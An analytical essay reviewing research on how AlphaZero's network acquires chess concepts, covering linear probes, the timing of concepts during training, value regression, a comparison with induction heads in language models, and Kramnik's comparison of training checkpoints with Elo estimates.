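Take a white bishop on a1 and a black queen on h8, at opposite ends of the longest diagonal. To recognise that the bishop can capture the queen, the network has to establish that the six squares between them are empty. One simple way is to let a signal travel along the diagonal. Let r(s) be 1 if the bishop's line reaches square s, and let p be the square just before s on the diagonal. Each convolution can then compute:

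r(s) = max(0, b(p) + r(p) − o(p))

Here b(p) is 1 if the bishop is on p, and o(p) is 1 if any other piece is there. The signal starts next to the bishop, crosses each empty square, and goes no further than the first piece in its path. With a pawn on d4, for instance, the value for e5 is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

| Block | First convolution | Second convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The line reaches b2 | The line reaches c3 |
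| 2 | The line reaches d4 | The line reaches e5 |
| 3 | The line reaches f6 | The line reaches g7 |
| 4 | The line reaches h8 | The network combines the line with the queen on h8 |

The last step computes max(0, r(s) + q(s) − 1), where q(s) is 1 if the black queen is on s. The result is 1 only if the line reaches the queen's square. A linear probe can detect this attack after the last step, but before it can detect only bishops, queens and perhaps shorter attacks. Since human games contain attacks of every length, the probe's score for queen captures should rise step by step as the network covers longer attacks.

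Nobody has shown that AlphaZero uses this procedure, and a faster one exists, in which a second signal travels from the queen towards the bishop. After three convolutions, the bishop's signal would be on d4 and the queen's on e5. A fourth convolution could combine them, so two blocks would be enough. No procedure could work in one block, because after two convolutions no activation depends on both a1 and h8.

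Distance therefore explains a rise over the first two to four blocks, but not one that lasts until block 10. The later rise presumably comes from steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, after the network has found an attack on a square, it may need a few more convolutions to combine the results from all 64 squares into a form that a sparse probe can use. Stockfish's total score depends on many such results.

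The developers of later chess networks saw the same limitation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that long-range interactions matter much more in chess than in Go, and that convolutions handle them poorly. It replaces convolutions with attention, which lets each square use information from every other square in a single step.

### Concepts that fade in the later blocks

Each block adds a correction to its input, so anything the later blocks leave unchanged passes through to block 20. A curve that rises and then stays level therefore doesn't show that the later blocks still use the concept. A falling curve is more informative because it shows that AlphaZero does more than accumulate information. The later blocks must have changed the numbers that the probe relied on.

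The preprint reports that in well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats, material and imbalance peaks at an early layer and then drops "dramatically" in later ones. Imbalance is the best documented of the three. Stockfish calculates it by multiplying piece counts, so two bishops, for example, can be worth more than twice as much as one. After about 100,000 training steps, this score becomes harder to read from AlphaZero's later blocks, and eventually a probe cannot recover it from block 20 at all.

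In the PNAS version of the study, the captions label two neighbouring plots as Stockfish's "material score" and mention the decline only for the second. The preprint's captions use the same label for the first plot but call the second the material imbalance score. The preprint's label must be right, because according to the PNAS text, too, probes can read imbalance from early layers but not from the last.

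The evidence for material itself is less clear. The preprint lists the difference in piece counts among the concepts that fade, using Stockfish's label for its material term. But it says earlier that material difference becomes *more* predictable with depth, even for a simple count. The two statements may refer to different functions, since Stockfish's material evaluation, unlike the simple count, also depends on the position.

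McGrath and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the network uses the information in a further computation and then discards it, or because it re-encodes the information in a non-linear form. In either case, they think these concepts are probably intermediate results that help later blocks but do not feed directly into AlphaZero's evaluation or choice of move.

Another of their results supports this for imbalance. When they predicted the value head's output from six of Stockfish's terms, imbalance received almost no weight in the trained network. Threats did receive weight, so they presumably affect the evaluation in some form. The later blocks may merge threats with other considerations into an overall judgement. Threats would then be hard to read out separately, and a separate count of them would be unnecessary.

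At least for imbalance, the "discarded" information must still be present in some form. Imbalance depends only on how many pieces of each type are on the board. The policy head uses only block 20 to assign probabilities to moves from particular squares, so that block probably still contains most of what is needed to work out where the pieces are. A non-linear probe therefore wouldn't show which of the two readings is right, since it might count the pieces and apply Stockfish's formula itself.

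The L1 penalty is a third possible explanation for the decline. Later blocks may add other information to the same activations, so that a probe has to use more of them to isolate the concept. The concept would still be encoded linearly, but the penalty would discourage the probe from using enough activations to read it out. Training probes with a much weaker penalty at each depth would test this. If the decline disappeared, neither of the first two explanations would be needed.

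Researchers often plot only the activations of a network's last layer. Because of the decline, whatever its cause, they would miss imbalance entirely in AlphaZero, although it can easily be read out from earlier blocks.

### What do the later blocks do?

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the blocks after the plateau either select moves or compute features outside their set of concepts. The second possibility is hard to assess with probes, because each probe can detect only a concept chosen in advance. They also searched for patterns without a list of concepts, but left most of those they found in the later layers unexplained.

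Some evidence for the first comes from Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tracked which Stockfish concepts each layer of a Leela network favours. It found three phases, which match those in the development of playing strength across layers. The concepts favoured vary erratically in the early layers, but most follow consistent trends in the middle and late layers. This network uses attention instead of convolutions, so its phases need not correspond to particular blocks in AlphaZero. But they suggest that the later part of a chess network can keep changing how it ranks moves in an orderly way, even where a probe's score for a human concept is flat.

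### The largest errors in the total score

The probe predicts Stockfish's score with an r² above 0.75, which leaves up to a quarter of the variation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues examined whether the largest errors were noise or had something in common.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 after a million training steps, where the probe was most accurate. These were the test positions where the squared difference between Stockfish's score and the probe's prediction was above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 positions in a test set of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Even if one position in ten offered such a capture, the odds of finding it in all 12 by chance would be one in a trillion.

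According to PNAS, the capture is also a *recapture*, part of a sequence of exchanges. Suppose that Black's queen has just taken White's queen on d1, where a white rook can take it back. White is down a queen, or about nine points, but material will be level after the rook recaptures. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the board as it stands, before the recapture. The probe is trained to predict that score from AlphaZero's activations, but its prediction is better for White, as if it partly accounted for the recapture.

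The preprint also maps the positions with t-SNE, which arranges points with thousands of coordinates on a flat surface so that similar ones stay close together. The outliers cluster on the map, which means AlphaZero's activations for them are similar.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further ahead during a series of exchanges and applies its evaluation function once the position is quiet, so the function doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search, they write, runs its simulations to a fixed depth, so a simulation may end halfway through an exchange. The network then has to evaluate a position in which one queen has been captured and the other is about to be, and it can do this well only if it takes the next move into account.

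"Fixed depth" is a loose description, because some of AlphaZero's simulations go much deeper than others. The argument still holds, because it assumes only that the network evaluates the position where each simulation stops, whether or not an exchange is under way.

The training loss alone might be enough to make the network account for obvious recaptures, since it penalises inaccurate forecasts of the final result. If White recaptures the queen and goes on to draw, the position before the recapture gets a target of 0, and a network that counted White as a queen down would be penalised. The same would apply to any network trained on game results, even with a different search.

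The probe's L1 penalty could also explain the outliers. It tends to pull predictions towards the average, so the largest errors will often occur where the true score is extreme. Human players seldom play on for long after losing a queen for nothing, so many positions in which White is a queen down will come from the middle of a trade. A probe that only underestimated extreme scores could therefore produce a similar list. The clustering doesn't rule this out, since positions in the middle of a queen trade resemble one another. Comparing the outliers with equally extreme positions in which White can't take back the queen would separate the two explanations, because if look-ahead is the cause, the errors should be large only when White can recapture.

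### How far ahead does the network look?

The mate-threat probe provides more direct evidence of look-ahead, meaning information about future moves that the network computes without any search. Establishing a mate threat from the rules requires finding a move that attacks the king, then checking that the king has no safe square and that no piece can capture the attacker or block the attack. Several of these steps depend on earlier ones and may involve pieces on the far side of the board. This fits the mate-threat curve, which keeps rising after most others have levelled off.

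McGrath and colleagues concluded from this result in the preprint that training has built "at least a single-move lookahead" into the network, so the search does not do all of the looking ahead. They connect this to the loss function, which trains the network to match the search's move probabilities. Those probabilities reflect what happened several moves later in the simulations, so a network that can anticipate some of those consequences will match them better. In the PNAS version, they write more cautiously that some one-step planning is "arguably" encoded.

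The caution seems right, for two reasons. First, mate threats tend to occur when the king is exposed and enemy pieces are close by. A probe can get part of its score from these signs without any information about the mating move. A harder test would pair each mate threat with a near miss, such as a position where the same attack leaves the king one free square. If accuracy stayed high on those pairs, the network would have to contain something specific about the move's consequences.

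Second, even a perfect score would not show how the network computes the answer. Experienced players recognise a back-rank mate (a rook or queen checking a king trapped behind its own pawns) without playing through the moves in their heads. AlphaZero may likewise have learned many such patterns, or it may work out moves and replies block by block. Both would count as look-ahead in the sense used here, because both provide information about a future move, but only the second resembles what people usually mean by planning.

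The mate-threat probe and the queen recaptures make it likely that the network takes some immediate consequences into account before any search begins. The mate threat is a single move by the opponent, and the recapture is a single move by the side to move. Neither result shows that the network looks several moves ahead, or that it uses the information the probes found when it picks a move.

Researchers have since pursued that question in Leela, whose network is publicly available. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, looking only at the network's move probabilities with search switched off. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used the same model. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can examine the activations for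 the square where a future move would land. The second study also used activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from an altered position and see how its output changes. Unlike probing, patching can show whether the network relies on the information.

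## When in training does each concept appear?

McGrath and colleagues report in PNAS that probe scores for many concepts stay low at every depth until about training step 32,000, then climb quickly. The preprint shows a similar pattern for Stockfish's total score, whose probe score is very low early on, rises substantially only after step 16,000, and levels off at about step 128,000. Training continues to step 1,000,000, so most of the growth happens in roughly the first eighth of the run.

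Step 32,000 is early in training. At the pace of the original run that Silver and colleagues describe, AlphaZero would reach it in about 25 minutes, but would already have played about two million games.

The training steps at which concepts appear are approximate. Most of the step counts McGrath and colleagues mention are 2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000. If they trained probes mainly at such widely spaced checkpoints, a rise "around 32,000" could have begun thousands of steps earlier.

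The number of pieces one side has can be read from the network with a probe even before the first training step. The match between Stockfish's threats term and AlphaZero's activations improves and then weakens as AlphaZero gets stronger. Stockfish's imbalance term becomes harder to detect in the later blocks after about step 100,000.

Drops in the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, may partly explain the later dates. The rate starts at 0.2 and falls to a tenth of its previous value after steps 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. The first drop comes just before Stockfish's total score levels off and at about the time imbalance starts to fade, so smaller updates may explain part of both changes. They can't explain the rise near step 32,000, when the rate is still at its initial value.

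### Does a second training run give the same dates?

McGrath and colleagues write in the preprint that the plots for the second seed match those for the first, and they call the consistency remarkable.

The training runs could have differed here too, since they differ on some other things, such as the best reply in a well-known opening. But McGrath and colleagues show the match in plots without measuring how close it is, and two runs are too few to show how much the onset typically varies. Both runs also used the same settings, so they can't show what would happen under others.

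### Predicting AlphaZero's own evaluation

A high probe score leaves open whether a concept has anything to do with how AlphaZero judges a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a second measurement, which works in the opposite direction. They took the concepts as given and used them to predict the value head's output, v:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for a position, w contains one weight per concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and is also the last step in AlphaZero's value head. For each checkpoint, they fitted the weights to 100,000 positions by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and v. They also tried minimising squared differences, but found that this systematically underestimated the piece weights.

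In one version, the concepts are simply the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose that the five weights are 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8, and that b is 0 (all invented numbers). The model then makes these predictions:

| The side to move is ahead by | w · c | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| A rook for a knight | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.38 |
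| A rook | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| A queen | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| A queen and a rook | 2.8 | 0.99 |

An extra rook adds 0.76 to the value of a level position, but less than 0.05 if the player is already a queen ahead. This makes sense because a player who is a queen ahead will usually win anyway.

Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. AlphaZero's values approach the conventional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 (for pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen) after about 128,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues used only positions where the two sides have different numbers of at least one type of piece, because other positions contain no information about the weights.

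The late date may result from dividing by the pawn's weight, rather than from AlphaZero misjudging knights and rooks until then. Early in training, the pawn's weight is presumably small and uncertain, so dividing by it gives erratic results. If the knight's weight were 0.06 and the pawn's were somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, the knight's value could be anything from 2 to 6 pawns.

### Are these values a product of the rules?

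In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had used almost the same formula to predict the results of AlphaZero's games instead of the value head's output. They estimated that a knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5.

The same method also gives piece values for AlphaZero's games under altered rules. When pawns can move sideways, the value of a knight falls to 1.8 pawns, a bishop to 1.98, a rook to 2.99 and a queen to 5.92, because each pawn can do more.

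This is good evidence that the familiar piece values (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) reflect the rules of chess and not just human convention. We would therefore expect a program that learns only by playing to arrive at roughly the same values. The result also shows that the formula can give other values when the data are different.

### Six broader concepts

In the other version of the model, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. If material had a weight of 0.5 and mobility 0.1, a typical difference in material would count five times as much as a typical difference in mobility before the tanh was applied.

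The two versions of the study date the results differently:

| Concept | PNAS | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Distinguishable from zero at step 2,000 | In use from step 16,000 |
| Space | Distinguishable from zero at step 2,000 | Emerges late, with a fairly low weight |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Distinguishable from zero only past step 8,000; substantial growth from 32,000 | In use from step 32,000 |
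| Imbalance | A minimal weight at step 32,000, which soon returns to about zero | A small negative weight that makes a negligible contribution |

The PNAS paper and the preprint give different dates for material, apparently because they use different criteria. In PNAS, McGrath and colleagues use the first step at which the 95% confidence interval for a weight excludes zero. The preprint appears to use the step at which the weight becomes large enough to notice. Suppose material has a weight of 0.02 at step 2,000, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03, and a weight of 0.3 at step 16,000. The first weight is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it would be almost invisible on a graph that also showed the second. The same difference in criteria can explain why space is among the first concepts in one version and a late one in the other.

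The early date for space is the less certain of the two. If the tests for the six concepts are independent, the chance that at least one concept crosses the 95% line by accident at a given checkpoint is about 26%. The intervals are also based on only three seeds, with three samples from each. If the calculation treated those nine values as independent, the intervals are probably too narrow, because samples from the same training run tend to be similar.

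The weights grew after step 32,000, perhaps because king safety, threats and mobility came to matter more in AlphaZero's evaluations, or perhaps because the evaluations became more extreme in general. If the quantity inside the tanh doubled for every position, all six weights would double too, even though no concept had become more important relative to the others. The ratio of each weight to the weight for material would better show changes in the concepts' relative importance.

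The concepts also overlap. A side with an extra rook usually attacks more squares, so it tends to score higher on both material and mobility. The weight on mobility reflects only what the other five concepts don't already explain. Likewise, the negligible weight on imbalance means that it adds little to the other concepts, so bishop pairs could still matter to AlphaZero.

### Readable, predictive and visible in play

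McGrath and colleagues point out that the weights for king safety, threats and mobility grow at about the same time as probe scores for these concepts rise sharply. Whether this is when AlphaZero learned them depends on what "learned" means. It could mean that a probe can read the concept, that the concept helps predict AlphaZero's evaluation, or that AlphaZero plays differently because of it, and these can happen at different times.

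A probe can sometimes read a concept from the network even when that concept doesn't predict the evaluation. Before training, a probe can already count one side's pieces, but none of the six concepts has a weight distinguishable from zero in predicting the evaluation. In the trained network, a probe can read imbalance from the early blocks, but imbalance has almost no weight in the prediction.

A concept can begin to predict AlphaZero's evaluation before a probe can decode it accurately from the activations. Suppose material has a correlation of 0.02 with the evaluation in a sample of 100,000 positions. That is about six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be chance, yet material would explain only 0.04% of the variation in the evaluation. A link that weak between a concept and the activations would not be visible in a what-when-where plot. This may be why material has a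 detectable weight at step 2,000, long before most probe scores rise sharply.

Changes in play can come at a different time from changes in the value head, because AlphaZero's moves also depend on the policy head and, in actual games, on the search. The value head might learn to rate exposed kings correctly while the policy head keeps suggesting the same moves. The search can also discover concepts before the network learns to encode them, as *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found for the board game Hex.

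AlphaZero's play changes in roughly the same period as its internal representation of concepts. It adopts standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Kramnik judged from its games that it had a solid grasp of material by step 32,000 but was still improving its handling of king safety after that. McGrath and colleagues suggest that material and its importance are "largely learned" between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and that basic opening knowledge follows.

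This sequence is plausible, but the windows overlap, and the evidence is too coarse to show which change caused which. The system saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so probing every checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 60,000 would show the order much more clearly.

### Why would material come first?

McGrath and colleagues find it reasonable that a basic understanding of piece values should come before an understanding of mobility. This may be because AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the results of games between recent versions of AlphaZero, and early versions play badly. If both sides regularly leave their queens undefended, an exposed king is a poor predictor of who will win, because the next blunder is likely to matter more. Extra pieces help even a weak player by giving them more chances to deliver checkmate by accident. King safety becomes a useful predictor only once the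 players are good enough to exploit an exposed king.

A simpler possible explanation is that material comes first because it is easier to compute. It requires only counting, whereas king safety depends on attacks, pawns and empty squares around the king. Training the same network from scratch on a fixed collection of strong games would help separate this explanation from the effect of AlphaZero's weak early games. If king safety still lagged far behind material, the difficulty of the computation would be the likelier cause, but if the gap mostly disappeared, the weak early games would be the likelier cause.

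Networks don't always learn in the order that people do. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and tested it on 100 "ladders", in which one player chases the other's stones across the board in a predictable sequence. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but the network learned them slowly and still made mistakes on them late in training. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise specific situations instead. So although AlphaZero and human beginners both start with material in chess, we can't assume that the network learns other chess concepts in the same order as people.

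### How far do the dates depend on the settings?

AlphaZero's training begins with a buffer of one million positions from completely random games. The network might learn little about chess until it has worked through these positions, and the rise in probe scores might only reflect the arrival of better games.

The untrained network's games come far too early to explain an onset after step 16,000. Each step uses 4,096 positions, so a million positions last for about 244 steps. According to the preprint, the network mainly learns from these games which moves are legal. The untrained network may keep producing games until the system first replaces it at step 1,000. By step 25,000, when standard openings begin to catch on, the system has replaced the game-playing network 25 times.

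The replacements probably affect the timing, because improvements in the network reach the self-play games only when the system installs a new copy. McGrath and colleagues expect that changing how often this happens would shift the onset. Installing a copy every 500 steps would move an event from step 25,000 to step 12,500 if only the number of replacements mattered. The shift would probably be smaller, because the network also needs enough steps to learn from each new set of games.

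McGrath and colleagues used the settings that had produced the strongest player in an earlier search, and did not examine settings that lead to much weaker versions of AlphaZero.

The Go experiments show that training settings matter. Tian and colleagues trained networks with three values of the constant that controls how much the search explores, and the networks improved at different rates. The network generally got better at ladders while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after each cut to the rate, and then recovered. A researcher who tested it only right after a cut could easily conclude that it had lost the concept for good.

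They also found large swings in strength from one checkpoint to another, which did not shrink when they lowered the learning rate. A single checkpoint can therefore be misleading. Training steps also differ in size between systems. Each of theirs used about 2,000 positions, half as many as AlphaZero's in chess.

The figure of 32,000 steps therefore describes one configuration of AlphaZero. The order in which concepts appear may hold for other configurations, but the evidence for that is also weak, because all the chess runs in the study used the same settings.

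### Is this like the sudden transitions in language models?

In PNAS, McGrath and colleagues write that AlphaZero's rapid development mirrors "phase transition"-like shifts in large language models. They compare AlphaZero with the models studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which examined how language models learn to use earlier parts of a text.

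Part of this ability comes from components called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of one) and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Flint", the model is more likely to predict "Flint" after the next "Captain".

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage was below 0.15 nats (a unit of surprise) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

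Both changes happen early and quickly compared with the whole of training, and neither coincides with a scheduled change in the learning rate. The timing also depends on the set-up in both cases. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

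But AlphaZero's concepts change less abruptly. In language models, the window ends at twice the token count where it begins, while the probe score for Stockfish's total score rises from step 16,000 to step 128,000, a factor of eight. AlphaZero's adoption of standard openings spans a factor of 2.4, which is closer to the language-model case. Comparing percentages of training would be less useful because the choice of a million steps was arbitrary.

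The studies differ much more in their evidence about causes. Olsson and colleagues changed the design of their models to make induction heads easier to form, and the timing of the jump in ability shifted with the timing of the heads' formation. In small models, removing the induction heads eliminated much of the ability. For large models, they had only correlations, in some cases from 15 points in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked the components of a small model and found that the sudden fall in its errors coincided with the formation of induction heads. It also cut the first layer's direct connection to the output at successive checkpoints and showed that the model relied on this connection early in training but hardly at all by the end. McGrath and colleagues did no such experiments on AlphaZero and identified no component whose formation could explain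 the rise in probe scores.

Another important difference is that AlphaZero learns from its own games, while a language model normally learns from text that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. Each improvement in AlphaZero can therefore lead to better data and further improvement. This feedback could produce a long period of slow growth and then a steep rise without any sudden change inside the network. For example, a quantity that grew by 20% each time the system installed a new copy of the network would increase almost a hundredfold over 25 copies, with most of the growth in the last few.

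The similarity to language models is therefore mainly in the speed of the change. Training on a fixed collection of strong games would also help here by removing the feedback between the network and its training games. If many concepts still became readable within a short window, that would be better evidence of a sudden change in the network itself.

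## What changed in AlphaZero's play between checkpoints?

McGrath and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaZero's development shows in its games as well as in its activations, so they asked Vladimir Kramnik to compare versions from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 of a single training run. Each version played 100 games against the next. Kramnik assessed the games before he had seen the study's other results. Doggers writes in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com report, that Kramnik received sample games, so he may not have studied all of them.

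The PNAS version gives these results:

| Match | Wins for the later version | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 32,000 against step 16,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 64,000 against step 32,000 | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Step 128,000 against step 64,000 | 52 | 20 | 8 |

The last row adds up to only 80 games, presumably because of a misprint.

### What Kramnik saw

Kramnik found the first pair the easiest to compare. The version from step 16,000 valued the pieces crudely and misjudged material in complex positions, so it entered exchanges that lost material and eventually the game. If it valued a rook at four pawns instead of five, for example, it would rate giving up a rook for a knight and a pawn as an even trade. The version from step 32,000 judged material well and exploited such mistakes.

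The main difference between the versions at steps 32,000 and 64,000 was how they handled king safety in imbalanced positions, such as those where one side has extra material and the other has an attack. The earlier version seemed to underestimate its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices. It also overestimated its own attacks and ended up in losing positions. Kramnik thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every other respect too.

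The last pair also differed in king safety, with the version from step 128,000 much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well against the attack, and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in the endgame and in positional play (manoeuvring for lasting advantages such as a better pawn structure).

### From match scores to rating points

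The Elo system predicts the stronger player's share of the points, s, from the rating difference D, counting a draw as half a point:

s = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D gives the rating difference that a match score implies:

D = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The version from step 64,000 won 79 and drew 20 of 100 games against its predecessor, for a score of 89 out of 100. This corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 · log₁₀(0.89/0.11), or about 363 points.

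The first match gives no such estimate, because a score of 100% makes the fraction infinite. But a version that won 97% of its games would win 100 in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true difference is probably more than 600 points.

The result of the last match depends on how its 20 missing games are counted. If they were draws, the later version scored 72%, which implies a difference of 164 Elo points. If the match had only 80 games, the later version scored 77.5%, which implies 215 points. A larger test of the same two versions, described below, found differences of 152 and 123 points, so the reported 20 draws should most likely be 40.

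Each match compares a network with one trained for twice as long, so the gain from doubling the training fell from over 600 points to about 360, and then to perhaps 160.

### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also said that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones, which Doggers compares to how people learn chess. Tactics are short, forcing sequences of moves, such as a fork or a sacrifice that leads to checkmate.

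In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues tested this remark with ten openings that tend to lead to tactical positions and ten that tend to lead to positional ones. The tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, in which the two sides often attack each other's kings. The positional set included the Queen's Gambit Declined and the Berlin, in which the players often exchange queens within the first ten moves. With 1,000 games per set, they estimated how much the later version had gained:

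| Versions | Gain in tactical openings | Gain in positional openings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 32,000 to step 64,000 | 365 | 343 | 22 |
| Step 64,000 to step 128,000 | 152 | 123 | 29 |

In both comparisons, the later version gained more in the tactical openings, but the first gap, 22 points, could easily be chance. The gains were 365 points in the tactical openings, equivalent to a score of 89.1%, and 343 in the others, equivalent to 87.8%. If each figure comes from 1,000 independent games, with about as many draws as in the games Kramnik saw, this gap has a standard error of about 17 points. The second gap is harder to attribute to chance because its standard error is only about 12 points.

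However, ten openings are a small sample of all tactical or positional openings. If the later version's expected score typically varied by five percentage points from one opening to another, the standard error of the second gap would rise to about 22 points. Results can differ even between two sets of the same kind of opening. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines, had Stockfish 16 play another engine, Torch 1, from two sets of balanced openings. Stockfish was 15 points ahead with one set and 24 with the other, although part of that difference may be chance too.

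Draws could also account for the gap. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the magazine *Chance*, points out that the Elo model has only two outcomes, a win or a loss. Counting draws as half a win pulls the estimated difference towards zero. The Stockfish project's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The first engine has clearly won, but by the formula above it is only about 60 points stronger.

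The same effect could make AlphaZero's positional gains look smaller than its tactical ones. Suppose the version from step 128,000 wins 6.5 games for every one it loses, as in Kramnik's match. Its advantage is 164 Elo points if 40% of games are drawn, but only 134 if 50% are. If the positional openings produced that many more draws, this alone would explain a gap of 30 points. Solid openings such as the Berlin have a reputation for draws, so the draw rates for the two sets would help test this explanation.

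A bigger problem is that the test provides little evidence about which skill came first. The tactical gains were larger in both comparisons. If AlphaZero learned tactics first and positional play later, we would expect the positional gains to be larger in the later comparison. Positional play may have caught up after step 128,000, but the test included no later versions.

Kramnik's comment on the last pair is ambiguous in the same way. The versions from steps 64,000 and 128,000 may have differed little in positional play because AlphaZero had not yet developed it or had already learned most of what it would learn.

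### Better tactics from a deeper search?

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the tactical gains may come from how the network guides the search. Early in training, the policy prior spreads its probability more evenly over the possible moves, so the search divides its simulations among more moves and can't follow any of them as far.

The effect on depth can be large. If 800 simulations covered three moves at every turn, they could reach a depth of about six plies, since 3⁶ = 729. With six moves at every turn, they would run out before completing the fourth ply, since 6⁴ = 1,296. The narrower search could find a combination that wins a piece on the fifth ply, while the wider one would probably miss it. Two extra plies make less difference in positional play, where a weak pawn may take 30 moves to lose the game.

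If this is right, the later version may be better at tactics without its network recognising any more forks or mating patterns. It would only need to be better at picking out the few moves worth searching. The network has learned this skill too, but a probe for forks doesn't measure it.

Sharpening the earlier network's prior would be one way to test the explanation. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 would turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The moves would keep their order, but the search would go deeper into those with the highest probabilities. If the earlier version then caught up more with the later one in tactical openings than in positional ones, search depth would be the likely cause. Giving the earlier version more simulations per move would be another test.

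McGrath and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial and say that establishing the order would take further work. An opening only makes certain kinds of position more likely. A Najdorf, for example, can still lead to a quiet rook endgame. The result of a game also depends on many skills, so a rating gain in "tactical" openings is only a rough measure of tactical skill.

### How far does Kramnik's assessment support the probes?

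McGrath and colleagues write that Kramnik's observations agree with the value regression, in which material became important before king safety. They describe a first stage of learning piece values, a second concerned with mobility, and a third of refinement. The agreement on king safety is fairly specific, because its weight in the regression grows substantially from step 32,000, which is also when Kramnik saw the difference begin. The link to mobility is looser, because it depends on counting king safety, attack and defence as "issues around mobility", and Kramnik's reported comments don't mention how freely the pieces could move.

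However, agreement on the order is weak evidence. There are only two possible orders for material and king safety, so a random guess would be right half the time. A chess teacher who had never seen AlphaZero would probably also guess that material comes first, because beginners learn it first. Kramnik could have expected the same without seeing the probe results.

He also knew how the games ended, or could see it from the moves. When an attack fails and the attacker loses, it is natural to conclude that the attacker overestimated it. The version from step 32,000 lost 79 of its 100 games against the next version, so a reader would find many attacks that it had misjudged, whatever its underlying weakness was. A shallow search could produce the same mistakes as poor knowledge of king safety, but the probes measure only the network, not the search.

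Kramnik's assessment seems to be decent evidence of how AlphaZero's play changed in this training run, which the probes can't show. He saw one version repeatedly lose material in exchanges and the next one exploit this. He also noticed that the version from step 128,000 could accept a sacrifice and survive the attack, which requires weighing material against king safety. No probe for either concept alone would detect that ability, so his assessment seems to offer only modest support for the probes' account of what the network had learned.

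### What would a stronger test need?

Kramnik was the only assessor and is also an author of the study. Several independent experts could label the decisive mistake in each game, using a fixed list of themes such as material, king safety and pawn structure. With five equally common themes, three experts guessing at random would all agree in only one game in 25, so frequent agreement would mean that their labels reflected something real in the games.

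A later study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including Kramnik, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess. The grandmasters solved puzzles before and after the teaching, so the researchers had scores to compare as well as opinions. The study tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero, but scored tasks would also help in comparing checkpoints.

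The experts should not know which version had trained longer. Removing the labels would not be enough, because the winner of a game is usually the later version, and in the first match it always was. The researchers could instead show short extracts that stop before the outcome is clear, shuffling together extracts from different pairings.

Researchers should also write down their predictions before anyone looks at the games. For example, they could use the probes from one training run to predict when king-safety mistakes would decline most, then have the experts label games from a second run. A prediction this specific could be proved wrong, unlike a general expectation that the network learns about material first.

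Fixed sets of test positions would be a cleaner way than whole games to compare tactics and positional play. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes an earlier chess program that learned by playing itself, used one such set to track positional skill during training. Each group of 100 positions in the set tests one strategic idea, and none of the positions contain deep tactics. The program's score rose to about 9,500 out of 15,000. Running this test and a tactical one on every AlphaZero checkpoint, with and without search, would show which skill improves first and how much of the improvement comes from search.

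Researchers with access to AlphaZero's checkpoints could also compare when the probe scores for tactical and positional concepts rise above those for the untrained network. They could use the concept groups from *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess network that simulates players of different strengths. The study uses 17 concepts for tactical patterns and 23 for positional structure, all based on those of McGrath and colleagues.

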